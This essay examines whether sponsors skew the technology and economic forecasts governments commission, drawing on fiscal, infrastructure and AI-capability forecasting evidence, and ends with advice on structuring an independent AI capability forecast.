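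The remaining problem is the choice of cases. People remember forecasts that failed badly, and self-driving cars and fusion are famous disappointments. Almost all early studies of traffic forecasts concluded that planners overestimate traffic. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues enlarged the sample ten to twenty times, the tendency to overestimate disappeared for roads but remained for railways. Our sample of eleven technology forecasts is about as small as the samples in those early studies. The solar power and Japanese survey cases reduce the problem, because their forecasters could err in either direction and did, but they don't remove it.

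### The choice of sources

The German and British contractors took their sales curves for self-driving cars from commercial forecasters, but sponsorship could still have influenced the result through the choice of source. The British contractors' sources gave forecasts of world sales in 2025 that differed by a factor of more than 50. With a range that wide, a contractor could influence the result by choosing a convenient source, or a sponsor by approving one, without anyone altering a number.

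A neutral contractor who always took the middle of three estimates would have made the same choice as the British one, though that choice looks suspicious because the lowest figure turned out to be right. If there was a skew, it lay in the pool of sources, which consisted of banks and consultancies that work for the industry.

The broadband case is more suggestive of a sponsor effect because general enthusiasm for technology would not explain the choice of source. SQW, which forecast the return on British broadband spending, relied on the network company BT's pessimistic view of what it would build without a subsidy, and this made the benefits of the subsidy look larger. Seifert and colleagues took their growth rate for AI from an optimistic source, Accenture, which sells AI services. In both cases the borrowed view raised the figure that the ministry would want to be high. Two cases don't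 prove a rule, and BT was the company best placed to know what it would build.

### Official and private economic forecasts

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from public finance. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compares governments' forecasts of economic growth and budget balances with the average of private forecasts collected monthly by the firm Consensus Economics. It uses only pairs of forecasts made within two months of each other, so both sides had similar information. The sample covers 26 countries for growth one year ahead and 12 or fewer for budgets, mostly up to 2013.

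The table gives the average signed errors, where a positive number means optimism. The last column is the gap between official and private forecasts as a share of the official error.

| Forecast | Official error | Private error | Share of the official error that private forecasters avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one year ahead (percentage points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Growth, two years ahead (percentage points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 11% |
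| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 77% |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 45% |

Both groups were too optimistic on average, and governments were more so. In growth forecasts, most of the official error was optimism that both groups shared. In budget forecasts, where a government has more at stake, the government's own contribution to the error was much larger. If technology forecasts behave similarly, a sponsor effect would add to a larger shared error, and would grow as more depends on the forecast.

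The gap between the two groups is statistically significant at both horizons, but most of the average errors are not, because a single recession can change them greatly. Frankel and Schreger point out that the gap can also be measured without outcome data. It also helped predict errors. When a government's two-year budget forecast was one point more optimistic than the private one, its eventual error was about one point larger.

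Their strongest evidence of motive concerns the euro area, whose rules cap budget deficits at 3 per cent of GDP. Between 1999 and 2007, euro-area governments were very reluctant to forecast a deficit above the cap. Their actual deficits showed no break at 3 per cent, and neither did private forecasts. General optimism would have lowered all the governments' deficit forecasts a little, but it would not have made them stop at the cap, above which a penalty procedure begins.

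Not every government's forecasts are too optimistic. Germany's one-year budget forecasts were slightly too pessimistic, more so than the private ones. *On the performance of US fiscal forecasts* (2020) reports that the Congressional Budget Office's errors averaged relatively close to zero between 1984 and 2016. The office serves the American legislature and runs no spending programmes of its own. Public money alone therefore doesn't produce optimism, and a stake in the result seems to matter more. Forecasts made outside national governments aren't necessarily better, though. Frankel and Schreger cite research in which the European Commission's forecasts were no better than those of the member states, and according to Unassuming Economist's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts?*, private budget forecasts for nine advanced economies also tended to be optimistic.

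These results only partly apply to technology forecasts. Officials wrote the forecasts themselves, one or two years ahead, for quantities that statisticians publish every year. A consultancy that forecasts car sales in 2035 has more freedom and will face less scrutiny, which might make the effect larger. But it has a reputation outside government to protect and no penalty procedure to avoid.

### Railways, roads and competition for money

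Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. They excluded two German rail projects with unusual results. In the other 25, passenger numbers averaged 51 per cent below the forecast, equivalent to an average overestimate of 106 per cent. Including the two German projects reduces that overestimate to 65 per cent. Road traffic averaged 9.5 per cent above the forecast, and large underestimates of road traffic were about as common as large overestimates.

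Governments sponsor most railways and most roads, so public sponsorship alone cannot explain the difference. The team argues that rail promoters have more reason to exaggerate because they compete harder for discretionary funds. In a survey of causes covering 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" ranked second for rail but was not among the main causes for roads. The team admits that this evidence is weaker than the traffic data. Some explanations came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data do not always separate the two. A politician's hope of getting people out of their cars would also inflate rail forecasts, even without competition for money.

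*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues that honest technical error does not explain inaccurate forecasts. If it did, errors should average about zero, and forecasts should improve as data and models improve. Neither happened in 30 years of passenger forecasts or 70 years of cost forecasts. Flyvbjerg concludes that optimism and deliberate distortion are the remaining explanations.

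The second step is not conclusive, because people can repeat an error for years without wanting to. Danish road planners did so, in the other direction, after the oil crises of the 1970s. They assumed that weak traffic growth would last, but traffic boomed again, and within a decade the average error of their forecasts rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this "assumption drag", the political scientist William Ascher's term for keeping an assumption that the data have already contradicted. The official solar forecasts look like another example.

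Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, extended the work to 2,062 public projects of several kinds. They concluded that planners typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50 and 200 per cent, depending on the type of project, though they acknowledge that their sample may not be representative. Actual benefits averaged 94 per cent of the forecast, so much of the error is in the costs. By comparison, sales of Level 3 cars came to less than 3 per cent of the German prediction. Even rail planners, who had a strong motive to exaggerate, were out by a factor of about two. Most of the vehicle error therefore probably came from the novelty of the product, since rail planners already know that trains work and that some people will use them.

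Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepts that the errors are large and systematic but disputes what Flyvbjerg and his co-authors infer from them. The database, which is not freely accessible, records construction costs and first-year demand. To calculate a benefit-cost ratio from these figures, an analyst has to assume that demand stays at its first-year level, or at least that later benefits keep the same present value, and that running costs and wider benefits can be ignored. Even if the estimated errors are correct, a project can still be worthwhile. If planners promise £3 of benefit for every £1 spent and have overestimated the ratio by 100 per cent, the project still returns £1.50 for every £1. Similarly, a sponsor effect in a technology forecast would not show that the ministry was wrong to fund the technology.

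### What researchers say about government clients

The LSE GV314 Group sent an email survey to 357 British academics, most of whom had written evaluations for government since 2005, and 204 replied. It then compared how often their reports supported the policy, according to who had set each report's questions.

| Who set the research questions | Researchers | Reports that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
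| The researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| The government | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

Pressure at later stages made little difference. Three quarters of the researchers whose clients asked them to change their findings reached a compromise. Of the reports that ended in compromise, 52 per cent were supportive, compared with 46 per cent of those where the client asked for no changes. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

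The figures on question-setting have an obvious alternative explanation. A department might dictate the questions for programmes it already knows are working and leave them open where it is unsure. The group could not check this, because it had promised anonymity and so did not ask about the precise topic. It also warned that academics have an interest in appearing able to resist pressure. The survey covered only academics. The group also classified 215 published reports and found that private consultants' were positive slightly more often than academics' (58 against 52 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

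Still, the result fits the technology forecasts well. The briefs for the vehicle studies asked how much the country could gain, which left no room for a loss as the answer. One survey respondent described a similar constraint on an experiment, in which officials did not allow a comparison with a realistic control group. In a technology forecast, the equivalent of a control group is what would happen to the same workers and money without the technology, and most of the briefs did not ask about that.

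### When an ambitious figure is useful

Ministries can reasonably defend high forecasts. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, describe how shared promises about a technology help to bring it about. Once enough firms and officials believe a promise, they treat it as an obligation, and they invest, hire and write standards to meet it. On this view a forecast is partly a signal to act, and judging it only by its accuracy misses its purpose.

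Coordination justifies a forecast only up to the level that coordinated firms can reach. Suppose carmakers will build 60,000 self-driving cars a year if a domestic factory supplies the sensors, and none if it doesn't. A sensor maker will build the factory if it expects orders for at least 50,000 cars. Without that expectation, neither the factory nor the cars get built. If the ministry publishes a credible forecast of 60,000, the factory opens, the cars follow and the forecast comes true. If the ministry instead publishes 200,000, the sensor maker builds a factory for 200,000 cars and wastes money on the 70 per cent of it that stands idle.

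Bangkok's Skytrain, a US$2 billion urban railway, resembles the second outcome. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the passenger forecast was 2.5 times the actual traffic. The platforms are too long for the trains, many carriages sit unused in the depot, and the company got into financial trouble.

The defence also requires that the people who read the figure can make it come true. In Germany the carmakers did what the forecast implied and developed Level 3 systems, but drivers did not want them at the price and speed on offer, and no forecast addressed to industry could change that. Britain lacked the necessary legislation, which was the government's responsibility. Solar power grew much faster than official forecasts suggested, and subsidies gave firms a reason to invest whether or not anyone believed a high forecast.

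An ambitious figure misleads most when officials use it to choose between options. If every ministry inflates the forecast for its own technology, money goes to the one that inflates most. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that good projects have lost out in this way to projects with "better" misrepresentation. They also note that politicians may use traffic forecasts to show intent, in which case the forecast is effectively a target. Targets, such as the German government's 2009 broadband promise, are legitimate, but readers need to know that the figure describes what ministers want.

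The economist Albert Hirschman made a bolder version of the argument in the 1960s. He thought that planners who underestimate the difficulties start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and then find creative ways to make them succeed. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg and Bester reject the idea based on data from 2,062 projects. If Hirschman were right, benefits should on average have exceeded the forecasts by enough to cover the extra costs, but they fell slightly short of the forecasts. The data mostly cover established kinds of infrastructure, so the idea might still hold for some new technologies. Solar power is the obvious candidate, though governments absorbed much of the cost when its early promoters were wrong.

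### A test that would settle the matter

To isolate a sponsor effect, researchers would need forecasts commissioned by different sponsors that answer the same question, for the same date and by the same method. No existing pair meets all of these conditions. KE-Consult, a consultancy, expected Level 3 cars to be in use by 2030 and to save Germany about €8.3 billion a year, according to its summary on the website of the German chambers of commerce (IHK). The economics ministry's study put the gain at €8.8 billion in 2025. The two amounts are close but measure different things, because KE-Consult counted savings, including fuel, and the ministry's contractors counted what German firms would produce. In Australia, two governments with opposite interests commissioned studies of the same network, but one study examined how to build it and the other whether it was worth building.

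A proper test would give every contractor the same brief, with a fixed date and a rule for deciding the outcome. Organisers would randomly assign contractors to different sponsors, such as the ministry that promotes the technology, the finance ministry and the national audit office. Each sponsor would manage its contract as usual, including commenting on drafts, and the organisers would keep every version. All contractors would use the same steps to get from sales to value added, but they should be free to choose their own sources, because that choice is one of the most likely ways for a sponsor to influence a forecast.

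Organisers would have the first result immediately, as Frankel and Schreger did, because any consistent gap between the groups would be a sponsor effect. The signed errors would later show which group was closer to the truth. The saved drafts would show whether the gap existed from the start or appeared after the sponsor's comments.

The difficulty is the number of forecasts. Technology forecasts differ so much from each other that a small effect is easy to miss. Suppose forecasts of the same quantity typically vary by a factor of three, which is modest by the standard of the 2025 vehicle figures, and suppose the promoting ministry's contractors come out 50 per cent higher than the audit office's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, the organisers would need, for each of the two sponsors:

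2 × 7.85 × (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5)² ≈ 115 forecasts

Here 7.85 is the standard factor for that chance and that threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. If the promoting ministry's forecasts were three times as high, 16 forecasts per sponsor would be enough. No government will pay for 230 studies on the scale of Australia's, which cost A$25 million. Short forecasts by individual analysts would be affordable, but they would leave out much of the contact between client and contractor, so finding no gap would be weak evidence about large commissions.

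## AI capability forecasts made for governments today

Several public bodies now publish documents about what AI may be able to do by 2030. Most describe a range of possible futures without saying which is likely, so they will be harder to check than the British vehicle forecasts. Researchers outside government have made AI forecasts whose dates have passed, and most were too cautious.

### What governments receive

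The best known of these documents is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The countries that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts had full discretion over the content, so they were more independent than most of the contractors in earlier chapters. They mainly summarised existing research. They presented four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

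*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The scenarios are based on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolated trends. The paper assigns them no probabilities, although most of the experts' expectations fell between the slowing and continuing scenarios. Nine government delegations also contributed to the paper, which doesn't record what they asked for.

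Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on every scale, and if progress continues, problem solving reaches level 4 by 2030. The OECD could check the scenarios by rating AI systems again in 2030. But experts have to interpret the level descriptions, and the indicators are still a trial version. If the OECD redefines a level, the new ratings won't be comparable with the scenarios.

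The most precise figures in the paper are for the length of tasks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, records how long human experts need for various tasks and then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon. For software engineering, Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months if progress continues. Eight doublings take 56 months, which is roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030:

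137 minutes × 2⁸ ≈ 35,000 minutes ≈ 24 days

The paper gives the same figure of 24 days. The horizon in mid-2030 would be 4 hours if progress stalls and 2 days if it slows.

The OECD's 24 days equal 35,000 minutes only if a day has 24 hours. METR measures working time, and 35,000 minutes is about 73 eight-hour working days. If the best system in 2030 has a time horizon of 300 hours, a reader who took "24 days" to mean working days would conclude that AI had beaten the forecast, but on the OECD's definition it would have reached only about half the forecast length.

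The assumed growth rate matters even more. For the accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues made each doubling 10 per cent faster than the one before, a figure they called "relatively arbitrary". At 30 per cent, the same level of AI would arrive in 2027, and at 3 per cent in 2034.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presents two years of the institute's tests on leading models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the tests covered more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as showing what these systems "can and cannot currently do", so the report measures capabilities and leaves forecasting to the reader. In some tests, performance doubled every eight months. A forecast that extends such a trend depends heavily on the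 rate. Over five years, doubling every eight months multiplies performance by about 180, every seven months by about 380, and every four months by about 33,000. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month rate for METR's earlier chart.

The other British document is *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from GO-Science, the office that advises ministers on science. It contains five scenarios for 2030, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and an annex on what has changed since the previous edition of April 2024. In that earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, officials wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions."

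No economics or industry ministry appears to have published a commissioned forecast of AI capability with dates and probabilities. Germany's economics ministry commissioned a forecast of the value AI would add to manufacturing, but it relied on a consultancy's assumption about AI capability.

| Document | Who ordered it | Method | Time horizon | Probabilities | Can outcomes score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
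| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | governments at the Bletchley summit | experts' review of research, with the OECD's scenarios | 2030 | none for the scenarios | hardly |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD, written by its own staff | nine interviews, research review, trend lines | mid-2030 | none | the task lengths only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Britain's science and technology ministry | its own tests | the present | none | it makes no forecast |
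| GO-Science | British government, written by its own staff | scenarios | 2030 | none | hardly |

A document that presents stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating AI progress as all plausible can hardly be wrong. That range may still be honest, since the experts the OECD consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. But a ministry deciding how many people to retrain, for example, can choose whichever scenario fits its existing budget. The American fusion planners of 1976 also offered several scenarios without saying how likely each was, and their readers remembered the early dates.

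The documents also depend on each other. The Safety Report took its scenarios from the OECD, whose staff thanked the Safety Report's writing team for its input. The OECD interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute. The OECD's task lengths come from METR, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart has spread far beyond specialists. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that many repeated observations came from a few sources. An official who finds that three reports agree may therefore be reading the same opinion in each.

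### How AI forecasts have fared

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI test scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13 per cent in mid-2022, but it was about 50 per cent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts in the field had expected even less, and the forecasts in the contest for 2023 were also too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, continued to underestimate progress.

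The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, found the same pattern in predictions it collected in 2022. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, on a general knowledge test called MMLU and on QuaLITY, a test of reading long texts. The median expert predicted that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035, but AI systems did it in 2025. The signed errors are therefore plus five and plus ten years, in the opposite direction from the errors in the fusion dates.

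Trend lines have also failed. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best language models improved from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024, so a straight-line forecast would have put success decades away. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 75 per cent. Averaging over many tests makes such jumps smaller. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale, on which a trend forecast from September 2024 would have been only slightly too low.

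Forecasters were still underestimating AI's progress in software in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. With ten months of the year left, Cotra, who now works at METR, decided that her forecast was much too low.

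These measurements also made part of the OECD's paper out of date before it was published. Hobbs and colleagues gave four hours for 2030 if progress stalls, but METR had already measured five. Even their accelerating scenario, followed month by month from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, implies less than five hours for February 2026, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks that long. Hobbs and colleagues had also stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. They were probably too cautious about the next few months, but that is weak evidence about whether their scenarios for 2030 are wrong.

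Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems surpassing people within a few years. An early checkpoint was a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion started by tdo (2025), pointed out that the best score had been about 64 per cent when the scenario appeared and was 75 per cent in August, so progress had been about half as fast as the scenario required.

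A wider objection is that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because employees choose which tasks to give AI and may keep the long ones. But the gap is too large to ignore, and Naam found that it was growing.

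In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR tests with longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, time horizons were still growing exponentially in some areas, but models did worse where success needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in mathematics and coding because a computer can check them.

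Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is weaker than the number of examples suggests, because MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY all test language models and the forecasts came from the same few years. One development, the rapid growth of these models, made all the forecasts wrong. In Steinhardt's first contest, forecasters also overestimated progress on robustness, meaning how accurately an image classifier labels pictures altered to fool it, which matters for safety.

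The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, which will produce a longer record of forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast METR's time horizons, which anyone can check. One of the panel's best-known results is harder to use. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened, but staff reported the average answer as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Someone who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", and that most would choose something slower, would have answered 25.

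### Cautious about capability, optimistic about value

Forecasts of AI's capability have mostly been too low, while the forecasts of economic value in earlier chapters were mostly too high. Both errors can occur together because value also depends on how many people use the technology. For example, a ministry might expect that by 2030 AI will be able to do 20 per cent of office work and that firms employing half of all office staff will use it fully. If AI can actually do 40 per cent by then, but only a tenth of office staff work for firms that use it fully, the ministry will have underestimated AI's capability and overestimated its value.

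20% × 50% = 10% of office work (forecast)

40% × 10% = 4% of office work (outcome)

The ministry underestimated the technology by half and still predicted two and a half times too much benefit.

A government that relied on the ministry's mistaken forecast would budget for tax revenue that never arrives and prepare too little for misuse. Economic gains need thousands of firms to reorganise their work, but a criminal who uses AI to break into computers needs only one capable model.

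A ministry that promotes AI has some reason to overstate its value, which justifies the ministry's programmes, and to understate its capability, which avoids awkward questions about safety and jobs. There is plenty of evidence for the first error and very little for the second. The German contractors in earlier chapters expected driverless cars to arrive later than they did and AI to reach factories earlier than it did, which fits both errors. But they were describing what German industry planned to sell and what enthusiasts expected to buy, and nothing suggests that a ministry asked them to play down the technology.

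There is also evidence against the second error. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources promotes domestic firms, yet *International AI safety report 2026*, its web summary of the Safety Report, lists cyberattacks and labour market risks and gives the full range of outcomes for 2030. A better test would compare documents from a single government. If its growth forecast assumes that AI will do a large share of office work by 2030 while its risk assessment assumes that progress has stalled, at least one of them fits its sponsor's interests better than the evidence.

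### Do safety bodies lean the other way?

Organisations that work on AI risk may have the opposite interest. Their work looks more urgent, and probably attracts more money and attention, if powerful AI is close. The public would also blame them more for missing a danger than for warning about one that came late. *AI 2027* is consistent with this, since its forecasters are concerned about AI risk and set their SWE-bench date too early. But they wrote for the public, and one wrong date is weak evidence of bias.

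METR's record is mixed. In 2025 it published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked about 20 per cent more slowly with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A body that wanted to make AI look powerful would be unlikely to publish that result, or the finding that models cannot design useful tests. Cotra's forecast underestimated the speed of AI progress.

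The strongest case for a lean is METR's estimate of how fast one company is improving its models. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

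| What METR measured | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark scale | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR's headline figure is closer to the 1.9 than to the 1.4, but the question was about Anthropic, so this was the natural figure to use. METR also published the lower figure and offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but this was its least certain estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power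 did not explain the speed-up.

A government's own safety body can have reasons both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI. The institute reduces the risk of bias by publishing measurements of existing models, which other testers can repeat, but its choice of what to test still affects readers' impressions. It concentrates on areas such as cyber security and biology, where progress is most alarming, and a reader who generalised from them to all work would probably expect too much of AI.

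METR accepts no payment from Anthropic but uses the company's models for free. METR helps the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute, so its methods and any errors in them are likely to reach official documents.

### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders cannot judge whether METR's estimate is too high, because they cannot see most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR's staff state there that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for their conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had taken place, and it included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It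 warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR's own access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was also limited.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. Both versions are true, but a ministry with only the public one could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3.

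METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind that report, including Anthropic's own research tests and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

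The same problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that improved unusually quickly on its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting human researchers rather than AI. Anthropic based this on interviews with the people involved, which it described as both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Forecasters need to know which explanation is right, because the next jump may not come for years if human ideas caused this one, but may come sooner if AI did.

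Anthropic's motives are hard for outsiders to judge. It recently sold shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but regulators and critics may respond to the same news by demanding limits. Its stated reason for the redactions is also plausible, since a competitor could learn from the details. Readers therefore can't tell from the redactions whether the withheld evidence would make progress look faster or slower.

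Forecasters who work from public data have less evidence than they may realise. The audit of AI forecasting evidence began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, but became a study of why the data could not support a forecast. According to the audit, few systems have both a published capability score and published figures for the resources behind them, which makes it difficult to calculate how much AI improves with more computing power. Tests also change between versions, so that scores are no longer on the same scale.

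A government that commissions a capability forecast today depends on AI developers much as the British broadband forecasters depended on BT. The developers know the most about how AI is likely to progress over the next few years, but they also have a stake in the forecast. Testing finished models, as the UK AI Security Institute does, gives officials good evidence of what AI can do now. The companies keep the results of unreleased models and the records of how quickly each generation improves on the last.

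## How to commission an AI capability forecast

Governments have few AI forecasts that can later be checked, so a ministry that wants one will have to commission it. The result depends largely on decisions the ministry makes before forecasting starts. The most important is who will write the questions, pick the forecasters and publish the answers. A ministry that funds the AI industry can pay for the forecast and leave these tasks to others.

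### Who owns the forecast

Budget forecasting offers a model. Some governments have an independent fiscal institution, a public body that doesn't answer to the finance minister for its results, to forecast their finances or check the forecast. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the official forecast. In 2017 the OBR said this was meant to reassure people that the forecast was not "politically motivated wishful thinking". It added that forecasters who have to justify their judgements in public make only judgements they are willing to defend.

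There is some evidence that such bodies reduce bias. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that the budget forecasts of 17 European governments were too optimistic by an average of 0.52 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 2.4 per cent three years ahead. Euro-area governments that had already broken the 3 per cent deficit cap were especially prone to forecast rapid improvements that never came. Among those governments, the average bias was smaller by 2.7 per cent of GDP at one year, and 2.8 per cent at two, if an independent institution in the country made its own budget forecast. Outside the euro area, where governments faced no sanctions for breaking the cap, independent forecasts did not reduce bias in this way.

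So independence seems to help most where the temptation to skew a forecast is strongest, and an industry ministry is strongly tempted to overstate the value of its technology. But governments that care about accurate forecasts may also be more willing to set up an independent body, as Frankel and Schreger acknowledge. In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) addressed this problem by using the different dates when countries introduced fiscal institutions. In a sample of 55 European and Latin American countries, errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of the introduction, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts after four to five. The study measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so it can't show whether the forecasts stopped being too optimistic.

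Metz and colleagues think budget watchdogs work through reputation, because governments gradually learn that someone will check their figures. That took years even though budgets produce results every year. A body that published only AI forecasts for 2030 would have no track record until then, so it also needs to forecast questions that can be settled within a year or so.

Independent forecasts also have to inform the decision. According to *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications* (Frankel, 2011), Chile has independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends behind its budget, and its official forecasts have not been too optimistic even in booms. No EU government in the 2013 study had a legal duty to use an independent forecast, though Austria's had to publicly justify departing from one. The Austrian rule would suit technology forecasts, since a ministry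 could still plan on a different figure but would have to explain why.

Independent forecasters still make errors. The market news service MNI quotes the OBR's finding that it has underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it at longer horizons, much like other British forecasters. The OBR's forecasts of output and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, according to a government answer reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament. So a ministry should expect an arm's-length body to remove some of the error, but not the errors shared across the field.

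The OBR's forecasts must also assume that the government will do what it has announced. In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for the following financial year, and actual borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR attributes the gap to persistent inflation, higher interest rates and a later decision to raise departmental spending. An AI forecast that had to assume new laws and data centres would arrive on time would repeat the mistake of the British vehicle forecasts. The owner should let forecasters also predict what governments will do.

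A national audit office or fiscal institution could be responsible for an AI forecast, but few have staff who can test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has such staff but belongs to a ministry that promotes AI. The audit office could sensibly control the questions and publication while the institute runs the tests. The office would also need enough resources. The Council of the EU notes that fiscal institutions can help foster sound budgeting if they have these and a strong institutional set-up.

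### What to ask

Suppose an economics ministry drafts this question: "What is the economic potential of AI for the country's accountancy firms by 2030?" The word "potential" encourages forecasters to estimate an upper limit and ignore possible losses. "AI" could mean anything from a spreadsheet add-in to a system that keeps the books unaided. No outcome in 2030 could show that the answer was wrong.

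The sponsor can fix this by splitting the question into the steps between a capability and its value to the country, and giving each step a date and a resolution criterion. The figures here are only an example.

| Step | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Of 200 bookkeeping jobs that the owner collected from real firms in 2026, what percentage will the best AI system on public sale on 30 June 2030 complete acceptably, for at most €20 a job? | Three accountants mark each result without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it, and at least two must accept it |
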